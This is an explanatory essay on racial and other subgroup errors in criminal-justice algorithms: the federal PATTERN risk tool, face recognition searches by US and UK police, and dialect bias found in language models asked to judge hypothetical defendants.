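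Other averages also hide errors on small groups. Among all men rated lower risk, 73% stayed free of recidivism, and leaving out Native American men would raise that figure by less than one percentage point. Errors in opposite directions also offset each other, so the smooth rise in recidivism from 10% to 78% across the four risk levels shows little more than that the tool works on average.

The reviewers noted in 2021 that the AUC does not measure how accurate the high-risk label is, and they added the other measures for that reason. But they also called an AUC of at least 0.714 "strong", and by that standard the general scale is a strong predictor for Native American men.

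### Which explanations fit

The general scale overstates Black men's risk by 6.6 points relative to white men's, while the violent scale understates it by 4.9 points. At the high level of the violent scale, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men were later arrested for violence.

One possible explanation is the weight each scale gives to criminal history, which can add 40 of a possible 109 points on the general scale but only 15 of 71 on the violent one. Only 12% of Black men were in the lowest category of criminal history, compared with 33% of white men. If unequal policing contributed to that difference, the scale that relies more on past records would overstate Black men's risk more. This fits the direction of both errors, but it doesn't fit their history:

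| Black men compared with white men at the same score (points) | Fiscal 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General scale | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Violent scale | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

Criminal histories were presumably just as skewed in 2014, when the general scale treated Black and white men almost equally. The developers had trained it on people released between 2009 and 2013. The growing gap suggests that something changed afterwards, such as whom police arrest or who leaves federal prison. The pandemic may also have contributed. The reviewers warn that it could distort results for people released in fiscal 2020, but it could have affected earlier releases too, since arrests of men released in September 2019 were counted until September 2022. Changes over time can't explain the results for Black women, whose general risk the tool already overstated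 by about 6 points in the earliest cohort.

The error on the violent scale has been stable, which suggests that its cause was already present when the developers built the scale. Black men may have had more exposure to violence after release, for instance because of where they went to live, and no item measures this. The error may also come from how the tool labels outcomes. PATTERN counts weapons offences as violent, and arrests for carrying a gun depend partly on whom police stop and search. The review doesn't separate weapons arrests from assaults or robberies, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

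The general scale overstates Black men's risk of arrest by 6.6 points. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the scale overstates their risk of offending by even more. The violent scale appears to understate Black men's risk, but unequal policing could account for some or all of that gap.

One of the two explanations in the 2021 review for the results for Native American men is that, until recently, reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to the national police network. Missing arrests would make men's records look shorter and their scores too low. This would affect the general scale more, since it relies more on criminal history. Consistent with this, the gap on the violent scale was only 1.4 points and not statistically significant. But the reviewers expected the problem to shrink as reporting improved, and the gap on the general scale has fallen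 only from 13.7 points to 12.5. If arrests after release also went unrecorded, the true gap is larger.

The second explanation is that serious crimes committed on reservations are tried in federal courts, while similar crimes elsewhere would be tried in state courts. Native American men in federal prison may therefore be more like state prisoners than like other federal prisoners, many of whom are there for drug or immigration offences. A formula fitted mostly to those other prisoners would fit them poorly. Lack of data is a less likely cause, because the training sample included about 5,400 Native American people.

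The error may also come from how the tool defines recidivism, a possibility neither review tests. General recidivism includes any return to federal prison, and people can be sent back for breaking the rules of their supervision without a new arrest. If supervising officers send Native American men back more often, that could explain why the error appears on the general scale but not on the violent one. Separate figures for arrests and returns would show whether this is right.

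### How many people a subgroup check needs

Separating results by race only helps if each group is large enough. For a proportion p estimated from n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Estimating a rate p to within five percentage points requires n people, where n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.05². The general recidivism rate in the 2024 review was about 45%, which gives an n of about 380. Estimating the difference between two groups with the same margin requires twice as many people in each group, because both estimates are uncertain.

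The 380 must also be the right people. A false positive rate needs that many who stayed free of recidivism, and a check on lower-risk ratings needs that many with such a rating. The review's figures for small groups differ a great deal in how much they can support:

| Result | People it rests on | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native American men rated lower risk: 47% without recidivism | 493 | 43% to 51% |
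| Asian men rated higher risk: 67% with recidivism | 151 | 59% to 74% |
| Native American women rated lower risk: 53% without recidivism | 187 | 46% to 61% |
| Asian women rated higher risk: 91% with recidivism | 11 | 59% to almost 100% |
| Asian women: 1% with a new violent arrest | 96 | almost 0% to 6% |

The finding about Native American men is well supported, but the 91% for Asian women, the highest such figure for any group, is based on only eleven women, ten of whom make up the 91%.

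In the last row, only one of the 96 Asian women had a new arrest for violence. The review reports an AUC of 0.716 for this group on the violent scale, which means that her score was higher than those of about 68 of the other 95 women. This AUC is just above the threshold of 0.714, and it is the same for all three follow-up periods because her arrest came in the first year. Three of the 91 results that the reviewers count as "strong" therefore depend on one person's score. The reviewers do advise caution about this group's results.

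A reviewer who treats every statistically non-significant gap as a pass is most likely to miss errors on the groups with the least data. The general scale overstated Asian women's risk by an estimated 9.9 points relative to white women's, slightly more than the 9.3 points for Asian men. The men's result was highly significant, but the women's was not significant because the data included so few Asian women.

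Pooling several years would enlarge the sample of Asian women, since the cohorts from fiscal 2014 to 2017 included another 522. But the tool's errors changed during those years, at least for Black men, so a pooled figure would be an average over time, not a measure of how the tool works now.

### Groups without a column

A review can compare only the groups that someone has recorded. The federal prisons use five categories, and each covers people with very different circumstances. The "Native American" category includes members of hundreds of tribes, some of whom return to reservations and some to cities. If missing tribal records are the main cause of the error, the error may be concentrated among men from reservations. If those men were half of the group and the score was right for the other half, an average error of 12.5 points would mean a 25-point error for the men from reservations.

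In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) called this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In one of their examples, a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87. Doctors had already treated most of the patients with collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. Hospitals most need to find the untreated patients, but the data had no label to distinguish them from the treated ones.

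Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discuss three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the likely groups in advance, but this is laborious and misses any group nobody thought of. They can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, or have a computer sort cases into clusters and compare the error in each. A prison agency could try all three, but the last two work only if its files contain some trace of what the group's members have in common. If the files don't record whether someone came from a reservation, the pattern may be impossible to find.

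A tool can also pass every check on single traits and fail on a combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Take 400 people who had no new arrest, with 100 in each of four groups, and suppose a tool wrongly flags these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 |
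| White | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 |
| Both | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The false positive rate is 20% for Black people, white people, men and women. But it is 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women.

Checking the PATTERN data by race alone would miss an error in how the general scale rates women. It rated 21% of Black women and 20% of white women as higher risk, although 27% of Black women and 34% of white women had a new arrest or returned to prison. When men and women are combined, the rates are 48% for Black people and 42% for white people, so higher ratings for Black people could seem reasonable. The reviewers found the error, which was 7.9 points at the same score, because they analysed men and women separately.

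They did not add a third trait. Combining five racial groups, two sexes and the tool's six age bands would give 60 groups, and only one of the Asian women was under 26. Testing 60 groups at the usual 5% level would also produce about three false alarms even if the tool were perfectly fair.

The number of combinations grows so quickly that checking each one becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated combination is computationally hard in general, though approximate searches found real violations in the data they tested. Their measure multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, since a large gap in a tiny group may be due to chance. This avoids false alarms, but it would also shrink the 12.5-point error for Native American men, who are 4% of the sample, to half a point.

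### Scoring errors, new cutoffs and a missing label

PATTERN has changed several times since its first version in 2019. After public comment, the developers removed age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, two items that critics expected to worsen racial disparities. The prisons began using the revised version, 1.2, in January 2020.

A year later, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) disclosed that the developers had made mistakes when building the tool. They had counted people who had only taken part in programmes as having completed them, and had counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. According to the institute's next review, correcting the data changed 37 of 60 weights. About one in ten people in federal prison would have had a different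 risk level, and more than 4% would have moved between lower and higher risk.

Staff made further errors in applying the tool. The prisons had to reassess 1,745 people because the scoring sheets contained misprints. Staff also added up the points by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the risk level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same files. The prisons automated the scoring in August 2021.

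The AUC did not reveal the faulty weights. It was between 0.77 and 0.79 for the four scales of version 1.2 and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the corrected version, 1.3. The reviewers found much the same racial gaps when they tested the original data, so these mistakes did not cause the gaps.

In April 2022 the attorney general adopted version 1.3 and raised the cutoffs. On the men's general scale, medium risk now begins at 40 points instead of the 33 the reviewers had proposed. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the aim was to make more people eligible for the extra credit and to reduce racial disparities in who gets it, while still protecting public safety.

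| Men, general scale | Released in fiscal 2017, proposed cutoffs | Released in fiscal 2019, new cutoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, Black | 50% | 41% |
| False positive rate, white | 24% | 19% |
| False negative rate, Black | 14% | 23% |
| False negative rate, white | 28% | 37% |

The two columns describe different people, but most of the change probably comes from the cutoffs. Fewer men who stayed free of recidivism missed out on the credit. Black men gained more in percentage points than white men, but their false positive rate is still about twice as high. The Justice Department acknowledged that new cutoffs would not correct the unequal predictions, since people with the same score still differ in risk by race. A single cutoff can't correct errors in opposite directions, because raising it brings the treatment of Black men closer to their actual risk but also gives a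 lower-risk rating to more Native American men, whose risk the score already understates.

The reviewers had the same problem when they tried to change the items. They looked for the item that contributed most to the racial gaps, adjusted its points and repeated the process. This reduced the gap for some groups, but the reviewers concluded that the method was unworkable with five groups because reducing the error for one could increase it for another.

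Another proposal is to change the label. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union argued that arrests reflect policing more than crime. It urged the Justice Department to count only convictions for new crimes, not returns to prison for breaking supervision rules. The department had said it lacked the data on convictions. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (September 2023) announced a research partnership with the university's data science programme, meant to produce a measure of reconviction. As of the 2024 review, it was not known when the data would be ready, and the project does not appear to have published any results since.

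Training the tool to predict convictions instead of arrests might narrow the gap for Black men if many of their arrests don't lead to conviction. It would help Native American men less if the errors on them come from missing records of their past. Leaving out supervision returns is simpler because it needs no new data on convictions, and it would also test one of the explanations for the errors on Native American men.

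The prisons' own records may be another source of error. Completing programmes can take 12 points off a man's general score, but Congress's audit office, the GAO (2026), found that the Bureau of Prisons does not keep accurate data on who takes part in the programmes that earn credit.

The law calls for a review every year, but the one from August 2024 appears to be the latest. In January 2026, it was still the most recent PATTERN review listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page. The next review was due to cover people released in fiscal 2020, the first group to include prisoners whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release and who may have gone home earlier as a result.

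## Face recognition in police searches

Reviewers of a tool like PATTERN can check its predictions only against arrests and returns to prison, not against what people actually did. Face search is easier to test because a tester who took the photographs knows whether two of them show the same person. Tests can therefore measure errors on small groups with little interference from skewed labels. Skewed records still matter, because police often search databases of people they have arrested.

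### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe, a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called its representation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the network on pairs of photographs. They adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to raise a pair's similarity score when both photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. The trained network can then compare photographs of people who were not in the training data.

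The software compares the probe with every photograph in the database and ranks the photographs by similarity. Police can choose how many of the top candidates to see, and can also set a threshold so that the software returns only candidates who score above it. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers choose their own scales for similarity scores. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of a match, and it may mean something different in another product.

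Testers need two measures:

- The hit rate is the share of searches that return the right person, among searches for people who are in the database.
- The false positive rate is the share of searches that return anyone at all, among searches for people who are not in the database.

This false positive rate is measured per search, and a false positive usually puts someone other than the person in the probe photo at risk. If police search for a thief who isn't in the database and the software returns a stranger, the stranger may become a suspect.

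### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score is 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B, because the network places group B's faces slightly closer together. Police use a threshold of 0.80 for everyone, and the database holds 30,000 photographs from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
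| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of two different people | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Distance from the average to the threshold | 5 standard deviations | 4.5 standard deviations |
| Chance of a false match in one comparison | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 290,000 |
| False positive rate of a search | 0.9% | 9.7% |

The last row uses a simple formula. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of photographs from the person's group, then

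false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and that false matches come only from the person's own group. Some products search in ways that don't fit these assumptions, but the formula shows why small differences matter. The threshold is far into the tail of both curves, where a shift of 0.05 changes the chance of a false match 12-fold.

A threshold of 0.85 for group B would make the two rates equal. But NIST notes that systems usually have one fixed threshold because they cannot adjust it to the person in the probe image.

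### Training images, photo quality and the database

One reason a group's faces may lie closer together is that the training images included too few of them, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network trained on photographs of only one Black person. It would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another. Developers cannot see this problem in the total error that training minimises, because a small group adds little to it.

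A 2011 study supports this explanation. It found that Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. But equal numbers of images may not be enough to close the gap. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset has equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently took up more of the picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists, research conflicts on how much of the gap comes from training data.

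Poor photographs mainly cause misses. If a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, the software may fail to match two pictures of the same person. NIST reports that false matches between different people occur even in excellent pictures, so better cameras would help police find the right person but would not remove the racial gap in false matches.

Every extra photograph in the database is another chance of a false match. If the database in the example held 360,000 photographs from group A and still 30,000 from group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of about 10%. But if heavier policing puts more of one group's faces on file, searches for people in that group will return more false matches, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group.

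Amazon used a version of this argument in a dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). When the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, it falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the mugshot collection might have caused the disparity, and that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for police work. The ACLU answered that a default setting this inaccurate was dangerous.

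### From *Gender Shades* to the current NIST tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), an influential early study of such errors, tested software for classifying a person's gender from a photograph rather than software for face search. The software was much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men.

In 2019 NIST published a study of face comparison and face search, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases. NIST found no earlier study of demographic effects in searches of a whole database. According to its later summary, false matches were more common for people from East Asia and Africa, but some Chinese algorithms made more of them for Europeans. Some search algorithms had only small gaps between demographic groups.

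Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. In NIST's test of pairs of high-quality photographs, the error rate fell to a third of its earlier level between 2020 and 2025. The gaps between groups remain large. The Federation of American Scientists calculated these from NIST's results as of March 2025, averaging over the ten best algorithms:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
| --- | --- |
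| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women and men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

The best algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. That is a 358-fold difference, but it compares two extreme groups, and the ratio of two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either estimate.

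Whether the gap in error rates between groups is closing depends on how one measures it. If errors fall from 4% to 2% in one group and from 2% to 1% in another, the difference halves but the ratio stays the same. Absolute differences have shrunk as algorithms have improved, but the trend in the ratios is less clear. Among leading developers that submitted several versions to NIST between 2018 and 2026, some greatly reduced the gap, while others left it unchanged or widened it.

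The choice of algorithm therefore matters. In NIST's guide, last updated in December 2025, searches for East Asian women with one algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, the rate was never more than three times as high. The makeup of the database explains little of the 200-fold gap. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which would produce at most a 3.4-fold difference by the simple formula.

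NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and countries may differ in their cameras or in how often officials attach the wrong name to a photograph. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that his company finds racial differences of about 1.5 times in practice. That would be a much smaller problem, but he has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders can scrutinize NIST's tests but not a company's internal experience.

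### The test of the UK police database

Police forces across the UK use Cognitec software to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteer actors, extras and police cadets. It built a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Because the groups were the same size, a difference in false positives could not come from one group having more photographs.

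In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of those searches. By that measure, it was 99.9% accurate, and almost equally accurate for everyone.

The gaps appeared in another 3,914 searches, for which the laboratory left the volunteer's own photograph out of the database, so any candidate returned was the wrong person.

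| False positive rate by threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
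| Hit rate, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate is 2.7%, but the rates for different groups range from zero to 9.9%. Checking by race alone would have given a rate of 5.5% for Black people, which does not reflect the rate for either Black women or Black men.

At a threshold of 0.90, where the software produced no false positives, it found 83% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with about 91% of white men and 99% of Asian men. A threshold strict enough to protect Black women from false matches therefore makes searches for Black men less useful, including in cases where the victims are Black.

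The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on only 60 women, and its 95% range runs from about 5% to 15%. The 0.1% rate for white women probably reflects a single false match. The often-quoted claim that Black women get almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is therefore very imprecise, although the difference is far too large to be chance. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls below five, but the gap between the two rates widens to 57 percentage points.

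These percentages don't apply directly to real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while police often have only a blurred still. The Police National Database is also about 100 times larger than the test database and isn't balanced by race and sex. If most of its photographs show white men, searches for white men will have many more chances of a false match than they had in the laboratory.

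### Innocent people flagged per 10,000 searches

Suppose police run 10,000 searches for each group in the laboratory's database, and half of the people they are looking for aren't in it. The number of searches that flag an innocent stranger is 5,000 times the false positive rate:

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 495 | 1,925 | 3,580 |
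| Asian women | 150 | 1,045 | 2,400 |
| Asian men | 265 | 790 | 1,930 |
| Black men | 20 | 310 | 1,340 |
| White women | 5 | 160 | 745 |
| White men | 0 | 80 | 420 |

The chance that an officer's result is wrong also depends on how many of the people sought are in the database. At 0.80, the 10,000 searches for Black women would return the right person about 4,970 times and only a stranger 495 times, so 9% of the results would be wrong. If just 1,000 of the 10,000 women were in the database, 994 results would be right and 891 wrong, so 47% would be wrong. With the same number of white women in the database, fewer than 1% of the results for them would be wrong.

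Without a threshold, the inequality would almost disappear, but only because all 5,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would return innocent people, whatever the group. Officers would then have to reject the false matches themselves.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

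That fall includes both right and wrong matches, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed all the false positives and only 8% of the hits. More hits would be lost with blurred photographs, because two pictures of the same person would score lower. The forces may have had a good case, but they would need to show how many of the lost candidates were the right person.

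The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

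UK police ran 291,341 searches of existing images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figures come from the police inspectorate, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. A rate that high suggests a lenient threshold, though the total may include searches of other databases. The rate doesn't show how many of the matches were correct.

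### Wrongful arrests and missing checks

The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches as of March 2026, and most of those arrested were Black. This count includes only cases that became public. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain the racial pattern, but so could police searching for Black suspects more often or having more Black people in their databases. Nine cases are too few to separate these causes.

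In each of the following cases, the software returned the wrong person and the police then failed to act on evidence that should have made them doubt the match:

- Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The probe was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no other evidence to support the match.
- Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.
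- A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

A more accurate algorithm might have prevented some of these false matches, but no algorithm can reliably identify a face that the picture barely shows. A search that returns the most similar faces will also tend to return lookalikes when the real suspect isn't in the database. Police could have caught the errors by checking whether the matched person was in the right state, or looked like the suspect in the rest of the footage.

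Having an officer compare the two photographs again is a much weaker check. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often more accurate than people, and that its mistakes tend to occur in hard cases, which people may also get wrong. An eyewitness who recognises the candidate may only be confirming a resemblance, since the software selected the candidate for looking like the suspect. In some cases, police have also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm a match.

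By November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a report on these searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's coverage of the findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Other users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

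The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces did not always record their searches, which makes mistakes hard to trace. Without those records, if no wrongful arrests are reported, that is weak evidence that there were none.

Police forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Liberty Investigates' earlier investigation, *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, found that they still held images of many people who were never charged or were later cleared in court. An unjustified arrest can therefore expose someone to false matches for years. If one group faces more of these arrests, it also faces more of that risk.

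### The case for the technology and the planned law

In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood called face recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching and said it had already helped police take thousands of dangerous criminals off the streets. New York police made 2,878 arrests using the technology in its first five years, and New Delhi police used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

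The Home Office's main example is a trial of live face recognition in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. Fixed cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, which led to the arrest of 173 people, including some wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas, we can't attribute that fall to the cameras.

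The Metropolitan Police also reported one false alert among almost half a million faces, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation. If the figure is right, false alerts were very rare in Croydon, but one is too few to show whether error rates differ between racial groups. The figure is also a poor guide to searches of the national database, because a watchlist is much shorter than 19 million photographs and gives each face fewer chances of a false match.

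Live face recognition systems can have racial gaps too. Essex Police paused its cameras after a study found potential bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force later said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could start using the cameras again.

In Home Office research from 2025, 64% of people favoured police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office.

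No single law governs police face recognition in the UK. The government plans to introduce one that would:

- require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race
- create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology
- establish a legal code of practice for the police, and a separate one for businesses
- require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence

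The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes these proposals as high-level. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the government would define proportionate use and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He expects the details in a Police Reform Bill.

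The government also plans to replace the algorithm. In December 2025 it expected the new one to be in use in 2026, but it now says that forces can start introducing it in 2027. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test a replacement from the company Idemia, and describes the new algorithm as "without bias". It earlier said that the algorithm had no *statistically significant* bias, which is a weaker claim. In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to be statistically significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its differences are not significant. With only 60 Black women in the test, a system with a real gap of that size could easily meet this criterion.

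### Whom police choose to scan

An algorithm with equal error rates would still burden one group more if police used it on that group more often. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the face with custody photographs and other databases. They did this to 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures, and the Guardian published them.

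| South Wales, 2025 | Ethnic minority share |
| --- | --- |
| People scanned at an officer's initiative | 24% |
| People arrested | 11% |
| Population | about 7% |

People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the 271 people scanned. Per head of population, they were about 4.2 times as likely to be scanned as everyone else. Relative to arrests, the ratio was about 2.6. The 95% range for the 24% share is roughly 19% to 29%, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

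Neither comparison settles whether officers treated people unequally. The population figure includes many people whom police had no reason to stop. The arrest figure is closer to the group that officers deal with, but if officers arrest people from minorities too readily, using that figure makes the scans look more proportionate than they are. A better test would compare how often scans of each group led to a correct identification. South Wales Police acknowledged the concern that its scans fall disproportionately on minorities, and has put its use of them under review.

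Differences in how often police scan each group multiply differences in error rates. If police scan one group 4.2 times as often per person and each scan is twice as likely to produce a false match, that group will face 8.4 times as many false matches per person. Scans that lead to arrests can also add photographs to the database, which creates a feedback loop like the one in place-based crime prediction.

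The National Physical Laboratory calculated that the choice of whom to search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the strangers ranked first when searches were spread equally over the six groups. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory weighted the searches by national arrest figures, in which Black women made up 1% of arrests. White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the strangers ranked first.

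Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in areas with disproportionately large non-white populations. The system produced thousands of false matches, and regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Staff confronted customers, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

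## Language models and speech transcription in police and court work

Skewed training data and hidden errors on small groups also occur in language systems. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The correct answer during training is whatever the writer put next, so if people have often written about a group with contempt, the model learns from skewed records. Speech recognition, which turns recordings into text, is more prone to hidden errors on small groups because it tends to work best on the kinds of speech that are most common in its training data.

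### One message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. In a "matched guise" experiment, sociolinguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

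The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. In one tweet, for example, bad dreams "be feelin too real", which is translated as "feel too real". The researchers put each version into a prompt about the kind of person who would say it, and recorded the probability the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompt never mentions race, so any difference within a pair comes from the dialect. They also used unpaired tweets, since topics vary with dialect in real life, and their main results combine the paired and unpaired tests.

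For the criminal cases, the prompt described a hypothetical trial in which the defendant's text was the only evidence. In one experiment, the defendant was charged with an unspecified crime, and the researchers compared the probabilities of conviction and acquittal. In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Preferred outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
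| --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The 12 model versions ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The pattern held for every model family tested, except T5, which did not show it for death sentences.

A test that named race would have missed this bias. GPT-4's strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when it was written in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers filter out openly racist text and use human feedback to discourage racist answers, but do nothing comparable about dialect. Larger models processed the dialect better but had stronger negative associations with it.

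Hofmann and colleagues concede that the details of their tasks are constructed. No court decides guilt from a tweet, and a model with no evidence about the crime should decline to answer, but the design doesn't allow that. The experiment is a good way to detect an association, but it can't show how much that association would matter in a case with witnesses and forensic evidence. That evidence might outweigh the association, or the dialect might affect how the model judges a defendant's testimony.

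Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) used a more realistic task, giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent and, unlike the judges, was not influenced by sympathy. So a model given a full case can disregard at least one irrelevant factor. But the experiment didn't vary race or dialect, and dialect is a much less obvious cue than a sympathetic portrayal.

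*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gives less reason for confidence. It tested whether a victim's apparent virtue or a person's prestige affected models' judgements. It found the models modestly fairer than people, but the results differed significantly between models and varied between runs.

### Has the effect shrunk?

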